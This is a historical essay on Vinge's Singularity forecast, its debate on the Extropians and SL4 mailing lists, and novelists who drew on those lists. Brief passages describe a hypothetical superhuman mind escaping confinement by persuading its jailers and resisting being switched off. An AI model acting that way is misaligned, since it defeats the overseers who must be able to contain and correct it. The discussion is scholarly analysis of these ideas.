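Because the list includes other routes, a failure of AI research alone would not refute the forecast. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence, the subject of his first story, was probably much easier than creating intelligence from nothing. However, the first three routes share a weakness, because they all depend largely on better hardware.

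Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computers. The science journalist and novelist Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The missing number was the computing power of the brain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes fifteen to twenty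 years, and a gap of ten billion about fifty to sixty-six. On the same trend, computers could therefore match the brain as early as 2007 or as late as 2058. Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* likewise attributes the range from 2005 to 2030 to an optimistic guess that machines a hundred or a thousand times better would be enough.

Vinge also expected the software to be difficult and wrote that machine minds would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That fits poorly with 2030, because the majority's range for the hardware alone ran to 2032.

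To get from the first superhuman mind to a runaway, Vinge used Good's argument that such a machine could design a better one, though he may not have learned the idea from Good. In 2003 he told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper, and he said elsewhere that he had looked for precursors when writing the essay. But he wrote in a note to the essay that he had heard in the 1960s of another of Good's ideas, a "Meta-Golden Rule" about treating inferiors as one would like superiors to treat oneself, so he may have heard of the intelligence explosion then too.

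Vinge thought that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. When Vinge quoted Good at length, he replaced Good's remark about taking science fiction seriously with an ellipsis. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* includes the remark. Vinge is very unlikely to have omitted it because he was embarrassed by science fiction, since ten of the 32 numbered sources in his essay are works of fiction.

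Vinge based his view of how fast the change would be on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such mental trials even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. In 2008 he told Orban that a hard takeoff of about a hundred hours was imaginable and very frightening, although most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought it terribly unlikely. The comparison makes a large speed-up easier to believe in, but it doesn't show whether the change would take hours or decades, since a machine that thinks quickly may still have to wait for experiments and factories.

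### What Vinge expected for people

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible at all, nobody could stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that people could not keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

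Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it was human in quality but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog, doubting that a thousand years of thinking at high speed would give it any human insight. He considered strong superhumanity the better guide to life after the Singularity.

Vinge counted human extinction among the worst outcomes, but thought there might be something more frightening. Superhuman minds would still have a use for roughly human-level ones as components, some so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. In the best case, humans would themselves become superhuman and treat those who chose not to kindly. Even then, someone who lived for many thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating themselves, and might come to feel little kinship with the person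 they had once been.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI. By the end of the essay, he was sure only that it might give people more options. He wrote that amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and that humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly built mind might lack.

### Which claims need a novelist

In the essay, Vinge says that when he began writing in the 1960s, radical ideas took decades to become familiar, but that the lead time now seemed more like eighteen months. He admits that he may just have been losing his imagination with age. He also says that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science, may have been the first to feel the coming change. They increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their unknowable beings millions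 of years away, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

Most of the fiction Vinge cites illustrates his argument but doesn't support any step in it. He mentions Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for a picture of the world changing within hours, Frank Herbert's *Dune* for laws against thinking machines, and Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness" for a mind that has lived too long. When he revised the essay for the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he dropped the references to Bear, *Dune* and Asimov without changing the reasoning around them. He also dropped the remark about the lead time of ideas but kept the opaque wall.

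So the four routes, the dates, the runaway, the difficulty of stopping it and the likely fate of people can all be judged without considering Vinge's experience as a novelist. A critic can challenge the dates by disputing the estimates of the brain's power, and the runaway by arguing that better designs get harder to find. The idea of the opaque wall, however, comes from what happened to writers when they tried to imagine the result.

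### From "I cannot write this" to "nobody can predict this"

A novelist has to say what superhuman machines want and what happens on a particular morning, while a forecaster can write that society will adapt to them without giving details. Fiction is therefore more likely to expose a vague assumption. If several writers start from different premises and all get stuck when superhuman minds appear, that is modest evidence that such minds are hard to imagine in detail.

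Writers get stuck at the opaque wall because they have already assumed that superhuman minds will arrive within the period of the story. Anyone who believes that AI will stall at today's level can write about the year 2300 without meeting the wall. The wall therefore follows from the forecast and isn't evidence that these minds are coming, or that they are coming soon. The *Omni* column correctly puts the prediction first and the writers' trouble second. The 1993 essay presents the same trouble as an early sign of the event, and readers can easily take it as confirmation.

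Vinge also did not say how many writers had felt the wall, and he named none in that passage. Many authors kept writing about galactic empires, and he could only have replied that they weren't extrapolating carefully enough.

The larger gap is between a story and a prediction. A novel needs motives, decisions and conversation that make sense to human readers, but a prediction doesn't. Vinge told Blaschke that the trouble was partly that neither he nor his audience was posthuman. Someone who couldn't write an engineer's next paper can still predict that the engineer's bridge will stand. Similarly, someone with no idea how a superhuman mind would reason might still predict that it will need energy, or that it will resist being switched off if that would defeat its aims. Such predictions may be wrong, but a novelist's failure to portray such a mind doesn't show that they are impossible.

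Vinge himself made several forecasts about what would come after the Singularity. In his essay, he says that superhuman minds will probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that pieces of a self may be copied and merged.

Vinge had another reason, separate from his writing, for calling the future unknowable. In a 1997 interview that More reprints, he imagined bringing Mark Twain forward to the present. Twain would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish never would. Vinge thought people facing the Singularity would be like the goldfish. The comparison may exaggerate how lost they would be, because humans, unlike goldfish, can form theories and reason in general terms about things they have never encountered.

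In a 1998 debate that Robin Hanson organised, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" on this point, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He retreated to a milder claim, that progress under superhuman minds would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to understand. He also said that if the change were gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. By 2008 he had moved some way towards Moravec's view, and told Orban that the unknowability might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

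The milder claim holds up well against these objections. Unlike the strong claim, it allows for planning, and it is much less dramatic than the comparison to a black hole.

### Fiction, mathematics and the Singularity that fails

When Blaschke asked whether the idea owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge said he couldn't tell which was the stronger influence. He added that his mathematical background didn't specially qualify him to reach such conclusions. The word "singularity" may lead readers to assume otherwise, since in mathematics it can mean a point where a function becomes infinite. Vinge said in 1998 that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He meant a place where a simple model stops working, by analogy with general relativity.

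Judging by the dated texts, Vinge's idea probably began in fiction. He was writing about amplified intelligence as a schoolboy, before he knew anything technical about computers and two decades before he used the word "singularity" in this sense. In 1998 he also suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". This history is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

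Vinge carried over from fiction the habit of working with several futures at once. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he advised software specialists to prepare for several scenarios instead of "betting the farm on one vision of the future". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he gave reading lists for different paths to the Singularity that mixed fiction and non-fiction. For the path in which AI research succeeds, he paired Good's paper with a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén.

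On 15 February 2007, Vinge spoke to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, about how the Singularity might fail to happen. His notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), give one plausible explanation, that nobody ever learns to write the software. Larger and larger software projects fail. Customers stop buying faster chips because they can't use them, so manufacturers slow down, and hardware stops improving before it reaches any physical limit. In Vinge's scenario for 2040, ageing enthusiasts wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

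Vinge had worked the idea out in fiction first. He created the Slow Zone to keep superhuman minds out of a novel, and it became a serious alternative to his own forecast. In 1998 he said his stories set there explored a future in which progress levels off within a few centuries and people look back on the twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams".

In the talk, Vinge described three versions of that future. In the first, nuclear war destroys civilisation and humanity dwindles to extinction. In the second, a smaller and better educated population lives through a long golden age. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, disasters and recoveries alternate for thousands of years. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope of long-term survival.

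In his notes, Vinge still considered the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), omits "non-catastrophic" and calls it the most likely outcome. The notes are the better authority, and the difference is large because Vinge considered many catastrophes plausible.

### The window to 2030

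The novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) made fun of Vinge's dates in a talk, observing that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. But 2005 was the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge, so its passing without a Singularity was only weak evidence against his forecast. Vinge's own confidence varied. He told Kelly in about 1995 that the Singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were right, and in the 1997 interview he called it one of the more plausible scenarios, not a certainty.

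As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left. Nobody has yet shown a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect, which was Vinge's standard in 2007. But one of his warning signs has appeared. In 1998 he said he would bet on failure if engineers kept building software by conventional, deterministic methods, but that the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Developers of the leading AI systems now train large neural networks on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, which is much closer to the second case.

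Forecasters disagree about the remaining years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047, assuming that it happens before 2100. Clark's event is close to the start of Good's explosion, so if it happens when he expects, Vinge's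 window will probably prove correct. If the institute's panel is right, Vinge was too early by nearly two decades or more.

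## How the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists used science fiction

In *origin of ideas, civilization, reading list*, posted to the Extropians list on 5 August 2001, Cahoon (2001) asked how many other members felt they had come up with the idea of the Singularity on their own. He felt that he had, and had been surprised to find an organisation built largely around it. His version was roughly the intelligence explosion that Good had described 42 years earlier, though Cahoon thought the idea was new to humanity.

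### How members came to the idea

Dan Clemmensen replied the same day, saying he had got the idea from Vinge. Clemmensen (2001) had been reading science fiction since about 1960, when he was ten. He thought most of its writers had missed the computer revolution, and with it the most likely route to the Singularity. He began thinking in those terms as soon as he read *True Names*, and he read *Marooned in Realtime* the year it came out. He dated his reading of *True Names* to 1980, a year before it was published, but a one-year error after two decades is little reason to doubt the rest of his account.

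Clemmensen started thinking about timescales only in 1995, when he got an Internet connection at home and found the website of Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist. He then decided that the Singularity was highly likely before 2006 and almost certain before 2015, and that only a civilisation-wide catastrophe could stop it before 2020. He wrote that it was well within his "personal planning horizon". He did not get these dates from the novels; in *Marooned in Realtime*, humanity vanishes in the twenty-third century.

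All three dates passed without a Singularity. The last claim was wrong, because no such catastrophe took place (the Covid-19 pandemic did not come close) and nobody had built a superhuman mind by 2020. The other two were claims about probability, which one outcome can't strictly refute, but Clemmensen was at the least badly overconfident. He was also early by the standards of his circle. In the poll of early 2002, list members expected the next great upheaval in 2017 on average, and Vinge had allowed until 2030.

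Other replies to Cahoon gave the idea a much longer history. Newstrom (2001) named H. G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come*, Orwell's *1984* and the 1970 non-fiction bestseller *Future Shock* as earlier versions. He concluded from them that every generation believes it is on the edge of some final upheaval, and that uploading and nanotechnology would become ordinary products and then boring ones. Walker (2001) traced the idea back to Plato and Aristotle, who thought the best people should become godlike through reasoning.

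Clemmensen objected to Walker that the Singularity was science, not philosophy, and called it a simple extrapolation of well-understood phenomena. Sandberg (2001) replied that the large-scale development of technology, and its interaction with culture and economics, was neither simple nor well understood. Less than a day before, Clemmensen had credited two works of fiction. This was consistent with his objection, since a person can meet an idea in a novel and find good reasons for it afterwards. But his confidence about the dates depended on the extrapolation being as simple as he said.

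Jim Fehlinger gave a much longer account of his reading in *Remembrance of things transhuman (long)* (Fehlinger, 1999). It began with Arthur C. Clarke's non-fiction book *Profiles of the Future*, which he found in a supermarket's paperback rack in 1963, when he was in the sixth grade. When he raised Clarke's speculations about immortality in class, some of the children got angry, and the teacher assured everybody that it was all nonsense. Clarke led him to Olaf Stapledon, whose *Last and First Men* follows humanity's descendants over two billion years. He recalled finding the Extropians decades later while searching the Web for discussions of the novelist Iain Banks.

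Fiction brought Fehlinger to the list, but most of it had not persuaded him. He had read and watched many stories in which aliens, DNA computers or a machine that speeds up evolution suddenly transform humanity, and he found none of these plausible as forecasts. He assumed that such changes would take tens of thousands of years or more. In about 1976 a friend startled him by saying that no recognisable human beings would be left within a thousand years. Fehlinger had never met anyone who took this for granted. He later shortened his own estimate to a few hundred years after reading *Marooned in Realtime*, which he found more plausible than most stories.

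Fehlinger later became a critic of the movement. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes his complaint that some hard-core futurists had started dismissing all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future.

Yudkowsky's conversion was the most sudden. He wrote in 1998 that he had known how he would spend the rest of his life from the moment he read *True Names*. Vinge's own commentary, rather than the story, probably changed his mind. Fehlinger mentions a particular paragraph in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, said that Vinge's "paradigm" had transformed his life and contrasted Vinge's stories with the afterword to "Bookworm, Run!". Readers found the commentary, a short piece of argument, only because they had bought a book of stories.

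All these people volunteered their accounts, and members with no memorable book to name had little reason to reply. The accounts show that some members, including one of the most influential, joined because of fiction, but not what share did.

### Where the vocabulary came from

Members took the term "Power", for a superhuman mind, directly from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and by 1999 they used it without explanation. In May of that year, two members remarked on how much talk there had been of Jupiter-sized brains, and one jokingly proposed a shell of ultra-dense matter around a dead star instead. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Jupiter brain substrate*, replied that "Real Powers Use Monopolium", a material made of magnetic monopoles, particles that nobody has ever found.

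"Jupiter brain" has a less certain origin. A member who asked about the term in August 1999 recalled first seeing it in messages by Perry Metzger, another Extropian. Sandberg (1999) thought it went back to Keith Henson, an engineer who had proposed converting the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg guessed that Stapledon was the first author to suggest a planet-sized mind. Bradbury (1999), who had tried to document the term's history, replied that Henson didn't claim the idea as his own. Ed Regis, a journalist who had written a book about Henson and other visionaries in about 1990, didn't know the term.

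The phrase therefore probably arose among the Extropians. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that Metzger or Henson had taken it from Stapledon, and there were other forerunners. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1978), a depressed robot complains of having a brain the size of a planet.

Robert Bradbury had already tried to retire the term for engineering reasons. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* he pointed out that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's available power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself. He proposed a better design and called it a Matrioshka Brain, after the nested Russian dolls. He said that an idea needs a cool name to become popular, and gave "black hole" as his model.

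The word "upload" comes from ordinary computing, where it means sending a file to another machine. It is unclear who first applied it to minds. The idea is older than the list. In Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), which Fehlinger read as a boy, a city's computers store the minds of its citizens and later give them new bodies. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described surgery that would move a mind into a computer piece by piece. Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists "What is uploading?" with questions on nanotechnology, freezing the dead and the Singularity, so the institute expected newcomers to need all four.

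Some terms borrowed from science fiction were used as warnings. Alexander Chislenko wanted a future of many independent minds trading with one another. He called the alternative a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the *Star Trek* villains who absorb individuals into a collective.

Of all these terms, "Power" had the most effect on arguments, because it came with the assumption that such beings are beyond human understanding. This is true in the novel because Vinge wrote them that way. Damien Sullivan recalled a message on the list that told him Powers were beyond our ability to comprehend and asked whether he got the picture. He answered that he did not. He had seen nothing to suggest that belief in such beings was more than religious faith.

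To explain his doubt, Sullivan asked readers to picture everything people could ever prove as a branching tree, and to imagine a Power that finds every branch known so far as obvious as counting. It could explore the next few layers much faster than people can, but a patient human might still be able to follow it there. He thought the gap between such a mind and ours was like the gap between a new computer and an old one with little memory, not between a computer and a wristwatch. This may be too optimistic, since in practice nobody could follow a proof that takes a million years to read. But Sullivan at least made an argument about what minds can do, whereas calling such a mind a "Power" took the answer for granted.

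### The shock levels

Yudkowsky's scale of future shock began as a defence of science fiction readers. In November 1998, while the list was discussing Newt Gingrich's resignation as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, one member remarked that reading or writing science fiction does not necessarily make a person sane or decent. Yudkowsky (1998) disagreed in *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down*, saying he would rather be governed by the first 535 members of Worldcon, the annual science fiction convention, than by any other government in history. (Congress has 535 voting members.) He claimed that reading science fiction makes people smarter, more rational, less gullible and less likely to panic about the future, and that this tendency was stronger in Extropians and stronger still in Singularitarians.

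He offered no evidence for this. Even if science fiction readers were calmer about technology, the reason might be that calm people are more willing to read science fiction. He then set out the levels.

| Level | Ideas a person can consider calmly | Yudkowsky's example of who is there |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | He gave none | Congress, which he said kept trying to censor the Internet |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, the technology in *Wired* magazine, the book *Future Shock* | Technophiles |
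| SL2 | Medical immortality, exploring other planets, new "alien" cultures | The average science fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading, rebuilding the whole body | The average Extropian |
| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human, rebuilding the whole mind, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

The practical rule Yudkowsky drew from the scale was never to introduce anyone to an idea more than one level above their own. Someone who still worries about virtual reality can hear about medical immortality, but uploading will frighten them even if they believe it. He also said he had been too enthusiastic to be at SL4 when he wrote his first essay on the Singularity.

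He therefore ranked ordinary science fiction fans two levels below the people he later founded the SL4 list for, though some of his description of the top level, which included "Powers", came from a novel. Readers had also been finding immortal cities and cosmic minds in Clarke and Stapledon for decades, so the average fan would have ranked much higher if the scale had measured familiarity with such ideas. The ranking makes sense only if most fans enjoyed these ideas in fiction but would have been alarmed by plans to carry them out, which is plausible, though nobody had checked.

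Members soon used the scale differently from how Yudkowsky had intended. In October 2000 one of them suggested that New Age believers score as high on it as Extropians but lack the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, replied that he had meant the scale to measure what no longer shocks a person, and that New Agers belonged at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He complained that just about everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people instead. He conceded that the audience gets to decide such things and that he should probably revise the document.

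The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted nanotechnology, invited visitors to its website to find their own shock level. It told them they had probably picked correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky", though boredom is a sign of a person's interests as much as of their lack of shock. The institute called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread, and suggested rewording the top level to make it friendlier to beginners. It also said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

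The numbering made that last point easy to forget, because a person who doubts nanotechnology looks like someone who hasn't reached a higher level yet. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a blog post that later appeared on LessWrong, treated the levels as beliefs about which technologies will arrive, and asked why people's levels mostly go up. Someone whose probabilities are well judged should not be able to predict that their own estimate will rise, because they would raise it at once.

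The post blamed the habit of imagining a single future. Suppose an ignorant forecaster gives four technologies (molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion) a 20 per cent chance each, and a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both expect an average of 0.8 new technologies. But if each describes only the outcomes they consider more likely than not, the first predicts none and the second predicts molecular manufacturing, so the second seems to have a higher shock level.

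Commenters objected that the post had misread the scale, which was about emotion. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can reasonably expect to fear heights less by the end. A former Singularitarian wrote that he was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, though this didn't mean he believed it would happen. That answers the puzzle about probability, but it also removes any reason to treat a high shock level as a sign of being right. People can get used to false ideas as easily as true ones, and reading a lot of science fiction is a good way to get used to both. Yudkowsky himself later wrote in *Eutopia is Scary* that "I shock you therefore I'm right" was among the most annoying non sequiturs.

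### The 1998 debate on Vinge's concept

Two months before Yudkowsky set out his levels, the Extropians made their most organised attempt to test the idea of the Singularity. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one point for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, though not Good, Minsky or Moravec. Vinge replied to each, and for two weeks from 6 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the list.

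Three of the thirteen, Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, were science fiction novelists, but they rarely used plots as evidence. Benford, also a physicist, argued that real processes always meet resistance, and that anyone who raced ahead would still have to protect their power supply from envious neighbours. Brin placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence that included Marxism, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s. He used the plot of a novel he was writing, in which robots hold back a human Singularity for thousands of years, only to illustrate one possible future.

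Max More called the Singularity "a wonderful plot device" but doubted that it described the likely future. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, partners and physical experiments, so it would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations. He expected a surge of progress over years or decades, and noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

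Hanson pressed the economic case on the list. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* he argued that the real disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, while Vinge suggested that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge's support for this was his comparison between the pace of evolution and the pace of thought. Hanson took it to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and raised two objections:

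1. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the human brain ran at the same speed throughout.
2. Computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century, while the rate of progress had hardly changed.

Hal Finney defended Vinge against both objections. To the first, that progress had sped up without faster processors, he replied that many things affect progress, so computers could still give it a further boost. To the second, that faster processors had not sped up progress, he suggested that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to matter much, and that simulations might be too crude to help until they passed some threshold. He thought computers could supply most of that thinking within a few decades, and later millions of times more than people do. Finney also doubted that economic growth was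 the right measure, since laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them.

Hanson answered that societies had always had more ideas than they could use. Following Finney's reasoning, he also estimated that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, or grow about 41 per cent a year. The world economy was then doubling roughly every twenty years. This would be by far the fastest growth in history, but Hanson wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind, since Vinge had written of changes within a month or two.

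Finney's threshold was a reasonable reply but hard to test, because it implies that little will happen until the threshold is reached. He had a better reply to the claim that people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have lived off people very successfully. These insects predict the few things about people that matter to them. People might predict posthumans in the same limited way, without following their thoughts.

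### Arguing from stories

Yudkowsky thought that stories might make Vinge's general claim easier to debate. In the message describing his conversion, he called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to analyse, and said that a debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". He suggested that members debate the model in *True Names*, *Marooned in Realtime* or Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, and listed four more titles. Without a specific model, he thought, they would exchange competing analogies and have no way to settle the debate.

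A story commits its author to details that other people can attack, but the author also chooses the outcome. Members who debated *Blood Music* could therefore learn whether its intelligent cells made sense, but not how likely such cells were. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this. He went on to list what a rational debate would depend on, and named the progress of computing, the behaviour of a self-improving AI, brain science and society's reaction, but no works of fiction.

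Sullivan made the most careful use of a novel. He began with what he called "literary abuse" of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Civilisations in the upper Beyond trade their goods for raw materials and art from civilisations lower down, which cannot make those goods even when they understand them. The individuals are much the same in both places, but conditions higher up allow better communication and therefore more complex organisation. Sullivan then rewrote the passage with the West in place of the upper Beyond. In this version, the West's advantage was trust, reliable contracts and widespread literacy, which let companies organise people for projects that no individual could grasp. He had heard it said that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747. He suggested that, in that sense, the Singularity had already happened, or we were living in it.

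Sullivan took the form of this argument from the novel and the evidence from economic history. He admitted that the upper Beyond worked by "authorial magic", so his argument did not depend on Vinge's galaxy being realistic. Its weak point is that it leaves out the minds of a different kind that live above the Beyond in the novel, when the dispute was about whether such minds are possible. A large company is more capable than any of its employees, but it still makes decisions only as fast as they can confer in meetings. Sullivan did raise a problem with defining the Singularity as the stage at which a science fiction writer can no longer imagine stories. A Singularity defined that way could arrive while an economist saw only a modest rise in national income.

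Writers could also protect a claim from criticism by giving it to a fictional character. Vinge recalled having said that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He added that he might have given the line to a character, "which is always safer". Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, had pointed out that physics appears to forbid signals faster than light, and that no computer, however intelligent, can solve some problems efficiently. Vinge agreed that these were clear goals that nobody could attain, so he had to give up the claim.

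Yudkowsky's own commentary read at times like the opening chapter of a novel. He wrote that primitive races pass through savagery, civilisation and science into Singularity, that some die out on the way, and that one race in a thousand is built for a long delay. Nobody has observed another race doing any of this. He said that these "facts" were really informed guesses, but the figure of one in a thousand had no source. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull from the piece and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies had told their followers that an event was both good and inevitable, whether or not this was true.

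In the same commentary, fiction also clearly contributed to a technical argument. Yudkowsky warned against giving an AI fixed goals, because the meaning of the words in a goal can shift. An order to serve humans fails if "humans" can come to mean robots. Unlike most people, he named his sources for the point, Asimov and the novelist Greg Egan. Readers can check the warning without having read either writer.

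### Hanson's verdict

On 15 September Vinge ranked the possible futures from most to least probable, though he said it was foolish of him to bet. First came a very hard takeoff from vast numbers of small networked processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Tied for third were the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are merging into a single organism, which would probably bring a very gentle change. Vinge attached no probabilities and did not say how far apart the first two were, so a reader could take the list as a forecast of either a hard takeoff or no Singularity.

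Vinge also said that the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted" by his concept. Hanson gave up the next day. He had assumed that Vinge's idea was specific enough to hold people's attention, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. Vinge's dramatic views on how soon and how fast this would happen were not part of the concept, and he was not willing to defend them.

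That was a little harsh, because Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid progress and named signs that would count for or against the Singularity, such as a shift to software methods that resembled biology. But he never said how much faster progress would become for a given gain in processor speed, and without a relationship like that an economist had nothing to test.

Hanson called Yudkowsky's first essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In it, computers double in speed every two years. Once computers as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The doubling times never add up to more than four years, so in theory the speed becomes infinite within that time.

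Hanson replied that the history of computing did not fit this argument. The number of people designing hardware had grown greatly over half a century without the doubling time shrinking to match, and he didn't expect that twice as many engineers next year would halve it. The comparison is imperfect, since hiring more engineers is not the same as speeding each one up, but anyone who says that more thinking will shorten the doubling time in proportion still has to show why.

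Yudkowsky answered that the sum was meant only to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". Given as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Yudkowsky was a teenager and nobody had started the project, so Hanson could not test his confidence the way he could test a claim about doubling times, against the record of the computer industry.

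## Novelists who drew on the lists and argued with them

The British writer Charles Stross wrote "Lobsters" in about 1998, while the Extropians were arguing over Vinge's concept. The story, about a man who wanders around a near-future Amsterdam giving away ideas, became the opening of *Accelerando* (2005), a novel that follows one family through the Singularity. Posting online as cstross, Stross said that he wrote the story in 1998 and that a magazine printed it in 2002. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) gives 2001 as the publication date, so he may have the year of writing slightly wrong too.

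### From a list post to a bar in Amsterdam

Max More reports that Stross credited the Extropians list, but this account is second-hand. Stross himself says that by the late 1990s anyone could see where things were going, which suggests a wider source. The text of "Lobsters" is better evidence of a debt to the Extropians than either statement.

Its hero, Manfred Macx, sits in a bar and complains that NASA wants to send people to Mars. He would rather take the planets apart and rebuild them as swarms of tiny computers, each layer running on the waste heat of the layer inside it. He calls the result a Matrioshka brain. The name and the design are Robert Bradbury's, and he had promoted the design among the Extropians as an improvement on the Jupiter brain. Stross might have thought of turning planets into computers independently, but he is very unlikely to have also named the result after a Russian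 doll by chance. He could have found the idea on Bradbury's website instead of the list, but either way it came from the same circle.

Bradbury had designed the Matrioshka brain to stop a planet-sized computer from overheating. In the story, Macx announces the idea without mentioning that problem, and his companion objects only that it sounds rather long-term. Readers learn what a Matrioshka brain is but not why anyone should prefer it to the alternatives.

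The lobsters themselves are weaker evidence. They are uploaded animals who want help escaping from the people who run them. In an interview published in January 1998, the Australian novelist Greg Egan suggested that the first conscious software might be a simulated lizard. The two writers could have had the idea independently, since anyone who took uploading seriously might begin with a simple nervous system.

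Readers could also go from the story back to the lists. In 2002, Slashdot linked to an interview with Stross in a post titled *Charles Stross Interview*, and a commenter there recommended "The Meaning of Life", a page on Yudkowsky's website, as background on the Singularity.

### Broderick and *The Spike*

Damien Broderick (1944–2025), an Australian novelist and critic, posted to the Extropians list and took part in Hanson's 1998 debate. In Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005), he recalled thinking that Vinge's Singularity was "a great SF trope but also probably true of the real world". He turned a great deal of material from the Web into *The Spike* (1997), a popular book about the Singularity, which he revised for American readers in 2001. He called the Singularity "the Spike" because he found Vinge's word "kind of clunky".

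Broderick's argument was close to Vinge's. He also depicted the Singularity in a novel, *Transcension* (2002), in which a superhuman intelligence offers everybody a place in a highly gratifying simulated past, and most people accept.

In *Accelerando*, Stross thanked Broderick among the people who had read and commented on his early drafts. Broderick had already spent years collecting, debating and dramatising the same idea, so their books could agree without either writer having copied the other.

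### Superintelligence with numbered levels

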